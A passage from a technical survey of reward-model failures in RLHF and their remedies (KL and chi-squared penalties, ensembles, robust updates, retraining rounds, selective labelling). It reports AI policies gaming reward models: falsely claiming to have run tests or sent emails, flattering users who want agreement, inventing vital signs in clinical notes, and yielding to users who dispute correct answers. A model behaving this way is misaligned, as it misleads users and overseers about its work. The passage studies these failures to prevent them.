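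When training the reward model, developers could instead account for what labellers can see. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true values, up to a constant that does not affect the optimal policy. In other cases, several sets of values fit every possible comparison equally well. The method also requires developers to know what labellers believe about events they cannot see.

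The theory does not cover false reports, because it assumes that what labellers see depends only on what happened. An assistant that writes its own report can claim to have run a test or sent an email when it did not. If labellers see only the report, a false claim gets the same reward as a true one.

### When users disagree

Suppose that every label is careful and well informed, but users want different things. They rank three possible responses to a prompt as follows.

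| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | A | B | C |
| 45% | B | C | A |

A majority of 55% prefers A to both B and C, but everyone prefers B to C. If labellers see each pair equally often, B wins (45 + 100)/2 = 72.5% of its comparisons, A wins 55% and C wins 22.5%. A Bradley–Terry reward model therefore puts B first. Its best-fitting scores are 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C, so it predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, when B actually does so 45% of the time. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy gives B 99.5% of the time.

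B comes first because the fit adjusts each response's score until the predicted number of wins for that response matches the actual number. When every pair is equally common, the scores rank the responses by their average share of wins, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses this way, assuming unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model that can assign any score to any response.

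Their theorem covers any hidden context, meaning information that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model. Here the hidden context is the group a labeller belongs to, but it could also be the labeller's instructions. Anthropic's data, for example, combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness.

Choosing B is not obviously a mistake, since nobody ranks it last, while 45% of users rank A last. But the result depends on C, which is nobody's first choice. A would win if C were removed. When C is included, A comes first only if labellers see the pair A and B more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs. So developers who choose which pairs to show also decide, perhaps without realising it, how to settle disagreements between users.

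*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes another difference from voting, which Dai and Fleisig pointed out. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce a vast number of responses, and the model changes as developers collect data. A response's score can therefore depend on which other responses the model happened to produce for comparison at the time.

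Comparisons also don't record how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose leaving it out benefits each of the 80% who don't need it by 0.1 points and harms each of the other 20% by 10 points. The average user loses 1.92 points, but the answer without the grant wins 80% of comparisons. Numerical ratings could in theory capture the loss, if people used the same scale for their gains and losses.

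Labellers who understand the system can also manipulate it. If A's supporters all claimed to prefer C to B, A would win 55% of its comparisons, C 50% and B only 45%, so A would rank first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues detect disagreement by training a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that the labels may depend on information the model does not have. On Anthropic's combined data, the method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without using information about which labels belonged to which goal. Penalising responses with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

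### Reward models for individual users

A personalised reward model takes the user or group as an extra input, so its score is r(x, y, u) instead of r(x, y). Here u could be an identifier, a description or some of the user's past choices. One design learns one set of features for all users, such as accuracy, warmth and brevity, and a separate set of weights for each user. A new user then has to provide only enough comparisons to estimate their own weights.

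In the voting example, a personalised policy could give A to one group and B to the other, so everyone would get their first choice, compared with only 45% under the shared reward model. A few choices might be enough to identify a user's group. Suppose users choose the response their group prefers 88% of the time. If a new user picks B over A once, the probability that they belong to the second group rises from 45% to 86%, and if they do so again, it rises to 98%. Real users differ in many more ways, and their preferences vary by topic, so a few choices would reveal much less about them.

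The conflict found in Anthropic's data is evidence that a single score can lose important information, but not that personalised scores serve users better. Evidence for that would have to come from a test on people whose choices the reward model had not seen.

Such a test could also miss an important risk. A model that predicts each user's choices more accurately will learn which users like to be agreed with. If half of users prefer to have their mistakes corrected and half prefer agreement, a shared model scores the two equally, but a personalised one scores agreement higher for the users who prefer it. In the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, the preference for agreeable responses was stronger when the user seemed unwilling to consider other views.

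Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a related form of personalisation, in which the policy reads a description of the user before answering. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement, each written for a particular fictional user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the effect did not come just from having a profile in the prompt.

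The profile's effect fell to about 4 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message. The users were invented and the messages deliberately difficult, so the figures do not measure how often personalised assistants flatter real people. The experiment also changed what the policy read, not how a reward model scored its responses. But it makes the objection plausible, since a reward model given the same facts about a user could learn to reward the same behaviour. OpenAI nevertheless listed more personalisation among its responses in its first account of the GPT-4o update, saying that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users.

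### Time, tools and expertise

Comparisons may still be useful despite these failures. Labellers often judge in a hurry, without the means to check an answer, and might choose better with more time, tools or expertise. Sharma and colleagues did not give their crowd workers internet access, for example, so their results do not measure how well people judge misconceptions when they can look up the facts. Better judgement could make a difference. On the hardest misconceptions, when the Claude 2 reward model picked the best of 4,096 deliberately sycophantic samples, about 75% of its choices were still sycophantic, whereas a perfect judge would have reduced that to about 25%.

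Giving labellers more time does not help if the reward model cannot use what they learn. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, one reward model learned from the judgements of people with no time limit, yet evaluators approved more wrong answers after the language model was trained with it than before. That reward model was not given the passage, so it could not check the answers against it. A reward model that learned from ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, but was given the passage, raised accuracy to 72%.

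Tools reveal only the errors they check for. The students who judged programs could write and run their own tests. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy and wrote slightly more tests, but still approved more faulty programs. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness itself, the policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. For the reading task, groups of three to five people without time limits provided the correct answers used for that reward. For programming, the reward used an average of 34 tests per problem, many more than the students wrote. Careful human judgement can therefore provide a good training signal, although it takes much more work than a quick comparison.

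Expertise would have helped in the GPT-4o case, where some expert testers noticed a problem that did not show up in users' ratings. In the installation example, even an expert labeller would need to see the hidden error message. Neither expertise nor access would settle the voting example, because those users already know what they want. Even with unlimited time, they would split 55 to 45, and the developer would still have to choose between A, B and a different answer for each group.

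## Remedies that limit how hard the policy is optimised

The remedies in this section leave the reward model unchanged, including its mistakes. Some keep the policy close to the reference policy. Others change how much a score can affect training, or use the scores only to choose among finished responses.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

A larger coefficient β on the KL penalty makes the policy settle closer to the reference policy. In early stopping, which needs no penalty, developers save copies of the policy during training, judge the quality of each copy and keep the best.

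Gao and colleagues tested whether the penalty does more than stop training early. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several values of β. The penalty made no measurable difference to the gold reward at a given KL divergence. It only made the gold reward level off sooner, as stopping early would have done.

The KL penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL divergence. The training objective favours a higher proxy reward whether it comes from better responses or from the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also noticed that PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

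Stopping training in time can still make a large difference. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained language models against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold reward. The reference policy had a gold reward of 16.37. Training without a KL penalty reduced it to 9.16, while training with the best KL coefficient raised it to 16.81. They measured each policy at the end of training, so the unpenalised policy might have done as well if stopped earlier.

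A weak penalty may not stop optimisation before the gold reward falls. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.01, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats and then fell, while reducing β to 0.001 made it collapse.

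Early stopping depends on a measure of quality other than the proxy reward. If developers use human judges, they need about 2,400 comparisons for each copy of the policy they check to tell a win rate of 52% from one of 50%. Early stopping also ends training on all prompts at once, although the policy may already be exploiting the reward model on some prompts while still improving on others.

### Limiting the chi-squared divergence

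Chi-squared divergence is another measure of how far the policy has moved:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] − 1

The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the policy's own responses. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so a very large ratio on a few responses barely raises it. In the heavy-tailed example from Kwa and colleagues, once in 1,000 times the policy gave responses that the reference model would give once in a billion times. That adds only 0.013 nats of KL divergence, but the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000.

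Suppose that training maximises the average score minus (β/2) · χ², where β is now the weight of the chi-squared penalty. Raising the probability of a response changes this objective at the rate r − β · π/π₀. At the optimum, this rate has the same value, λ, for every response that the policy gives, since otherwise it could gain by moving probability from one to another. Therefore

π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) = (r(x, y) − λ) / β

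for responses that score above λ, and zero for the rest. The value of λ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The ratio now grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. If scores run from 0 to 8 and β is 0.5, the chi-squared penalty lets the optimal policy multiply a response's probability by at most 17. A KL penalty with the same β would allow a factor of nearly nine million.

The table applies the formula to the four summaries of the beach post. The proxy gives the false summary D a score of 8, but D's true value is −1. The best honest summary, C, has a true value of 3.

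| β (chi-squared) | Share of C | Share of D | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.9% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.6% | 1.60 | 1.46 |
| 0.25 | 49% | 3.0% | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 6.9% | 3.34 | 2.73 |
| 0.01 | 49% | 51% | 5.55 | 0.96 |

The true reward reaches 2.7 with the chi-squared penalty, but does not exceed 0.79 at any β with a KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the chi-squared policy has a KL divergence of 3.0 nats from the reference policy, not much less than the 3.46 nats at which the KL optimum had a true reward of only 0.13, so the better result does not come from a smaller KL divergence. A weak chi-squared penalty also fails, as the last row shows. The example also favours the chi-squared penalty, because D is fifty times rarer than C under the reference policy. If D were as common as C, the penalty would do much less to limit its probability.

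The chi-squared divergence also limits how far the reward model's errors can mislead. The average size of the error on the policy's responses equals the average of (π/π₀) · |error| on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√(1 + χ²) · ε

where ε is the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. A policy that always gives C has a 1 + χ² of 20, and one that always gives D has about 1,000. Their KL divergences are 3.0 and 6.9 nats, which differ far less. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a version of this bound for score differences, which are all that comparisons can determine. They also build the limit into DPO by replacing log(π/π₀) in its loss with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀), and they clip the result because the ratio for a whole response can be enormous.

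Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee about true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward among the reference policy's responses, and measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ) / ρ

In the beach example, ρ is 0.93. At β = 1 in the table, the formula guarantees a rise in true reward of at least 0.39, and the actual rise is 0.53. When the right-hand side is negative, the formula does not guarantee a rise. To estimate ρ, developers need true judgements of a sample of responses, which may not include rare ones like D.

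The evidence from training for preferring a chi-squared penalty to a KL penalty is weaker than the theory. In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the best chi-squared penalty gave a gold reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the best KL penalty. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 among the KL runs, although the chi-squared runs varied less. The experiment clearly shows that some limit is better than none, but it does not clearly show that chi-squared is better than KL.

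For agents that act over many steps, whether the penalty applies to changes in the agent's actions or in the situations it reaches may matter more than which divergence the penalty uses. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a simulated insulin controller on a proxy reward that gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. The controller could cut each dose slightly and keep its actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose gradually drifted far outside the healthy range. Training with a penalty on actions did not improve on the reference policy, but training with a penalty on the situations reached did, because that penalty grew as the patient's glucose drifted. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a single chat response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

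### Constraints and bounded rewards

Developers often add several rewards together, such as one for relevance and one for detail. With fixed weights, the policy can keep raising the detail score after more detail has stopped helping readers. Moskovitz and colleagues instead hold each reward near the level beyond which it stops being useful (*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, 2023).

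Each component has a weight that changes during training. If the target for detail is 3 and the policy's average score is 2, the weight rises. If the average reaches 3.4, the weight falls and can become negative, which makes training push the average back down. Developers no longer have to choose the weights, but they have to find the targets, which requires some measure of true quality.

A target for the average score does not control individual responses. Suppose developers hold the average proxy score for the beach post at 3, the score of the best honest summary. Among policies with that average, the one with the lowest KL divergence gives the false summary D about 26% of the time, because D's high score offsets the low scores of A and B.

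Kwa and colleagues suggested bounding the reward that a single response can receive, to protect against extreme errors. One way is to subtract the score of a typical response and apply the logistic function, σ, to the result. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the new reward is the probability that a labeller would prefer the response to the typical one. If summary B, with a score of 1, is the typical response, the new rewards are 0.27 for A, 0.50 for B, 0.88 for C and 0.999 for D. D's lead over C shrinks from 5 points to 0.12.

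With these bounded rewards and a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives C 83% of the time and D 5%. But at β = 0.02 it gives D most of the time, because D still has the highest reward. Bounding never changes the order of the scores, so it has no effect on best-of-n. It also shrinks the real differences among very good responses, and the experiments with squeezed scores showed that a policy learns slowly when its usual responses earn nearly the same reward.

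### Updates that allow for errors

Two methods from 2026 change the training update according to how wrong the reward model might be. One of them, SignCert-PO by Ono and colleagues, estimates how easily an error in the reward model could flip the sign of each advantage. A flipped sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

Let h be the list of features from which a scalar reward model's final layer computes the score. A response's advantage depends on how far its features lie from the average h̄ of its group. If the layer's weights change by a total distance of τ, the advantage can change by at most τ · ‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that could flip the sign is therefore

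Δ = |advantage| / ‖h − h̄‖

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the error it allows for. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the group average, giving Δ values of 0.25 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first advantage falls to 0.3. The second becomes −0.5, so training makes that response less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. The method sets ε so that a chosen share of the advantages in each batch changes sign.

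The researchers compared it with Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation, and with three other remedies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the gold judge rated each policy's response above a human-written one. The gold judge was a larger reward model for the two smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the others.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr.GRPO | Best of three other remedies | SignCert-PO |
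|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings and took almost no extra computing time. On instruction following, Dr.GRPO left both policies worse than before training, while SignCert-PO improved them. But several of SignCert-PO's leads over the next-best method are small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers also tuned every method by its gold win rate, which a developer without a gold judge could not do. The gain from SignCert-PO was largest when the reward model was trained on little data.

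SignCert-PO does not replace the KL penalty. At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with SignCert-PO too. It also would not correct an error that the reward model learned from consistent labels. If labellers consistently preferred flattery, a flattering response could have an advantage too large for a small change to the reward model's weights to reverse.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider every set of true rewards that differs from the proxy scores by no more than a total of δ. Standard robust optimisation chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these sets. This can be too cautious, because it guards even against cases in which no other policy would do much better. They instead choose the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, which is how far the policy's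 reward falls below that of the best policy for the same set of true rewards.

Suppose three responses score 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. Standard robust optimisation gives the top two responses equal probability. In the worst case, one of them loses 2 points, and the average reward is 1.5. In the worst case for regret, a response that the policy gives too rarely gains 2 points. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret gives the first response 75% of the time and the second 25%. Its regret is at most 0.75, whereas the equal split could have a regret of 1.5.

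In training, the method adds a bonus to the rewards of high-scoring responses that the policy seldom gives. Its allowance for error grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against a proxy that agreed with the gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. Standard robust optimisation raised the gold reward by at most 0.79, PPO by 1.20 and GRPO by 1.27, while the regret method raised it by 1.43.

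These are peak values, so developers would still have to stop training at the right moment. A simpler version of the method, which gave the whole bonus to one response and kept δ fixed, reached only 1.17, less than ordinary GRPO. The researchers also used the gold reward model to set the initial allowance and tune the other settings. They prove that their method does at least as well as standard robust optimisation whenever the proxy ranks all responses to a prompt correctly. But in that case the best policy is to give the highest-scoring response, so the proof shows that the method is less cautious than standard robust optimisation, not that it protects better against a wrong ranking.

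### Selecting responses at generation time

Selection means scoring a policy's responses before users see them and withholding those that score low. Developers can use best-of-n or a threshold rule, in which the policy generates responses one at a time and the user sees the first that scores high enough.

If a share p of the policy's responses to a prompt passes the threshold, each accepted response takes N = 1/p samples on average. This follows from N = 1 + (1 − p)N, since one sample is always drawn and the process starts again with probability 1 − p. For the beach post, a threshold of 3 admits C and D, which make up about 5.1% of the reference policy's responses, so an accepted summary takes about 20 samples on average.

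Pass rates differ widely between prompts, so the average pass rate can greatly understate the number of samples needed. If half of all prompts have a pass rate of 50% and the other half 1%, they need an average of 2 and 100 samples per response respectively, or 51 overall. The average pass rate of about 25% would suggest only four. Developers therefore need to limit the number of attempts. With a limit of 100, a prompt with a 1% pass rate would still fail 37% of the time.

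With a selection threshold of 3, no summary that scores below 3 reaches the user, however often the policy produces one. But selection follows the reward model's scores even when they are wrong, so about 2% of the accepted summaries are the false summary D. If a developer raised the threshold to 4 to improve quality, only D would pass. Every accepted summary would then be false, and each would take about 1,000 samples to find.

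Best-of-n has the same weakness when n is large, because it returns D whenever D appears among the samples. With 16 samples from the reference policy, this happens 1.6% of the time, and the average true reward is 2.07. With 100 samples, D appears 10% of the time, but the average true reward rises to 2.61 because the samples almost always include C. With 1,000 samples, D appears 63% of the time and the average true reward falls to 0.47.

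*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can decline in this way once n passes a critical value. It also proposes a method that uses rejection sampling to draw from the chi-squared optimum without training. The method accepts each response with a probability proportional to how much more common the optimum makes it. A response with an extreme score is therefore more likely to be accepted than others, but not certain to be. Drawing more samples brings the result closer to the chi-squared optimum rather than to the highest score.

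The researchers tested this on school mathematics problems with a general-purpose reward model. As n grew, best-of-n's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the new method's accuracy did not decline. Developers still have to choose the strength of the chi-squared penalty, and the method cannot correct the reward model's errors on responses that the policy gives often.

Under the threshold rule, accepting a smaller fraction of responses takes more samples and raises the bound on the average error. If the rule accepts a fraction p, it needs 1/p samples on average. Accepted responses become 1/p times as common as before, so 1 + χ² also equals 1/p. By the earlier bound, the average error on accepted responses is at most ε/√p. A rule that accepts one response in 100 could therefore make the average error ten times ε, if the reward model's errors are concentrated in the responses that pass.

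### What a limit gives up

A limit on optimisation keeps down the probability of every rare response with a high score, whether or not the score is deserved. Suppose the beach post had not ruled out swimming, so that D was accurate and its true reward was 8. With the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.1, which worked best in the table, the policy would still give D only 7% of the time, and the average true reward would be 3.34. With the KL penalty at β = 0.5, which gave the worst result when D was false, the average would be 7.99.

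*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* expresses this trade-off as a bound. Choose any policy as a target, and let C be its average ratio π/π₀, or 1 + χ². Leaving out constant factors and a further term for error on the target's own responses, a policy trained with a chi-squared penalty falls short of the target's true reward by at most

βC + ε²/β

The first term, the improvement that the penalty prevents, grows with β, while the second, the harm from exploiting errors, shrinks. Their sum is smallest at β = ε/√C, where it equals 2ε√C. If the error ε is 0.01, this minimum is 0.09 for a target that always gives a response with a reference probability of one in 20. If that probability is one in a million, the minimum is 20 points, which guarantees nothing if scores range from 0 to 8.

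A better algorithm cannot remove this limit. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that any method that only samples from the reference policy and scores the samples will in some cases fall short by at least a quarter of ε√C. Developers can reduce the shortfall by making the reward model more accurate or by starting from a policy that gives good responses more often. They cannot calculate the best β in advance, because it depends on the true quality of policies they have not yet trained.

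## Remedies that correct the reward model

Developers can try to fix the reward model's mistakes instead of limiting optimisation. They can combine several reward models, collect new labels, check scores with a stronger judge during training, or remove a bias they already know about. A corrected reward model may do well on fixed pairs of responses and still fail once a policy trains against it, so results from full reinforcement learning are better evidence of whether a correction works.

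### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. The models are usually trained on the same comparisons but start from different random seeds. They tend to give similar scores to responses like those in the comparisons, but their scores may differ on unfamiliar ones, so a large difference suggests that a high score could be a mistake.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets how much disagreement lowers the combined score. The table applies them to two summaries of the beach post, with invented scores and λ = 0.5.

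| Summary | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (accurate) | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| D (false), one model badly wrong | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| D (false), all three wrong | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.4 |

If only one model badly overrates D, the mean still ranks D above C, but the other two rules rank C first. If all three models make the same mistake, every rule ranks D first.

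The scores also need a common zero point, which comparisons do not supply. If one model's scores were all 10 points lower than the others', its score would always be the minimum, and the ensemble would have no effect.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment with smaller open models. They trained five reward models on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some runs reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO and with best-of-n, up to n = 12,500.

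With best-of-n, the gold reward did not fall when the ensemble used the minimum or the variance rule, but it did fall when the ensemble used the mean and the labels were noisy. In the main experiment, ensembles ended with a gold reward about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and about 75% higher with noisy labels. With PPO, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation, but they stopped it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop it, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

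These results come from full reinforcement learning, but the label errors were random. Real labellers share some errors, such as the 2019 labellers' preference for copied sentences, and every member of an ensemble would learn those. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (2023) that members with the same pretraining make correlated errors, according to the summary by Wang and colleagues in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*.

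Later experiments fit that title. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy gave in to users who disputed its correct answers. The rate was 34% before PPO, 68% after PPO with one reward model and 50% after PPO with the average of several.

Reward models from different families should share fewer errors, but they still learn from the same labels. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen policy on the lower of two scores, one from its usual Qwen reward model and one from a reward model of another family. The policy's responses grew to 728 tokens. Language-model judges preferred them to the starting model's responses 61% of the time, compared with 67% when the policy was trained on the Qwen reward model alone.

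### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models has to run five networks on every response. Weight averaging combines the models into one network by averaging their parameters, so only one network has to run. If the models differed only in their final layers, the new network's score would equal the mean of their scores, because a final layer computes a weighted sum of features. When the earlier layers differ too, the new network's score can differ from that mean. A single network also gives no measure of disagreement, so developers cannot take the minimum score or subtract the variance, as they can with an ensemble.

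In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared the two methods in PPO training, using reward models from successive rounds of data collection. Averaging the weights worked about as well as averaging the scores, and neither did much better than using the newest reward model alone. The researchers note that earlier work had found weight averaging better than ensembles. The results may differ because each reward model in their experiment had learned from different data. When they replaced the 70-million-parameter reward models with 160-million-parameter ones, ensembles improved the most.

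### Fresh comparisons on the policy's own responses

Developers can also collect comparisons of the new policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again, as Christiano and colleagues did with Pong, and Stiennon and colleagues did with summaries.

Wolf and colleagues measured how much each round helps, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of labellers. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

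In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences and was closer to the proxy reward. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version.

Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. By the fourth round, the reward model had four times as much data as the first, and more data helps by itself. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 pairs from the same source and used them for best-of-64 sampling. As the data increased, the share of the rise in proxy reward that was not matched by a rise in gold reward fell from 42% to 25% and then to 17%. Wolf and colleagues also tested reward models trained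 only on the latest 1,000 pairs. These did worse than the models trained on all the data but much better than the first-round model, which was also trained on 1,000 pairs, so fresh responses help even when the amount of data stays the same.

The results also depended on where each round started. Restarting from the supervised model every time was the most reliable choice, although it discarded whatever the policy had learned. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Its responses had become less varied, which left the algorithm fewer alternatives to learn from.

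### How repeated retraining can fail

Retraining creates a feedback loop, because the policy's responses become the reward model's next training data. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a policy that takes this loop into account. Each response earns a score from the current reward model, but it also affects later scores by changing that model. This policy would maximise the current score plus a term for the response's effect on later scores.

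In a simplified case, where raters give each response its true value u and the reward model takes one small step towards it, the second effect on the response's own score is proportional to

−(r − u) · ‖∇r‖²

Here r is the current score and ‖∇r‖ measures how strongly the score depends on the reward model's parameters. If the reward model overrates a response, r − u is positive and the term is negative, because the next round of labels will lower the score. A far-sighted policy would avoid that response. PPO and similar algorithms omit the term and treat the reward model as fixed, so they train the policy toward overrated responses until the next retraining.

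Honest labels on those responses should then correct the error. But a reward model that is too simple to represent people's preferences cannot be right about every response, and correcting it on one kind of response can make it wrong about another. In a simulation that used ten numbers in place of text, true quality had a single sharp peak, and the reward model was a small neural network that kept learning from the latest 50 samples. Ordinary training first moved the policy towards the peak and then away from it, which Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. The collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger reward model often reduced it.

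Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the missing term to the reward. Since u is unknown, one variant uses the change in a response's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining lowered the score of a flattering answer from 2 to 1.5, the reward for that answer falls by a further amount proportional to the 0.5 drop.

The researchers also tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with another language model in place of human raters. Instead of using PPO, they had the policy write eight responses at each of 500 steps and trained it to imitate the one with the highest reward. On 817 questions, a language-model judge preferred the policy trained with the estimated correction 242 times and the ordinary one 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that consulted the rater when choosing among the eight responses won by 440 to 256, but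 access to the rater's preferences could account for much of that lead. These comparisons suggest that the correction helps a little, but they do not show that ordinary retraining had made the language model worse than it was at the start.

### Choosing which responses to label

Labels are expensive, so developers want to label the responses where the reward model's errors would do the most damage. Sampling from the reference policy is a poor way to find these responses if those errors are rare. The reference policy gives the false summary D once in 1,000 samples, so 100 labelled samples would include it only about 10% of the time.

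Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, bound the damage in terms of where the labels come from. Suppose that developers label responses drawn from a distribution ρ, use the labels to correct the reward model and then train the policy to its exact optimum. Compared with training on the true reward, the policy's objective (average true reward minus the KL penalty) falls short by at most

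C · V / (2β)

Here β is the KL coefficient, and V is the variance, over ρ, of the errors that remain in the corrected scores. C is the largest factor by which any policy that training might produce could make a response more likely than it is under ρ. If ρ is the reference policy and training might produce a policy that nearly always gives D, C is about 1,000.

Developers could instead train a policy on the uncorrected scores and label its responses. In the beach example at β = 0.5, that policy would give D almost every time, so a single label would probably reveal the error. But suppose another false summary, F, is as rare as D at the start and has an undeserved score of 6. The trained policy gives D 98% of the time and F 1.8%. If the labels correct only D's score, the next policy gives F 88% of the time. Another round of labeling would reveal F, but each round requires another training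 run.

Envelope sampling, the method that Dandapanthula and colleagues propose, tries to reach both errors in one batch. Let s be the probability of a response under the policy trained on the uncorrected scores. If the response's score were S points too low compared with all the others, the correctly trained policy would give it with probability

s / ( s + (1 − s) · exp(−S/β) )

The method computes this for every response and samples in proportion to the results. The full version also limits how wrong the scores can be on average. Rare responses gain the most. With S = 2 and β = 0.5, the share of F among the labelled samples rises from 1.8% to 31%, while D makes up 62%. Developers usually cannot verify the theory's assumption that the true scores stay within a known distance of the uncorrected ones.

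In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter policy wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A language-model judge scored the notes for completeness but overrated those with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. A stronger model stood in for physicians and labelled eight notes, and another model used these labels to rewrite the judge's instructions.

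| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with the starting policy's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but quality hardly rose above its starting level. The policies were trained with DPO, not online reinforcement learning. The judge was a generative reward model with written instructions, and eight examples can be enough to change an instruction. A scalar reward model would probably need many more labels to learn the same correction.

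A second test used questions on which the user believed a wrong answer. The policy could choose only between that answer and the correct one, so the researchers calculated the optimal policy instead of training one. The starting policy was wrong 3.1% of the time, and the optimal policy for a judge that rewarded agreement with the user was wrong 37.7% of the time. The error rate stayed above 33% after 256 labels on the starting policy's answers, but was 2.1% with 256 envelope samples.

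### Audits by a stronger judge

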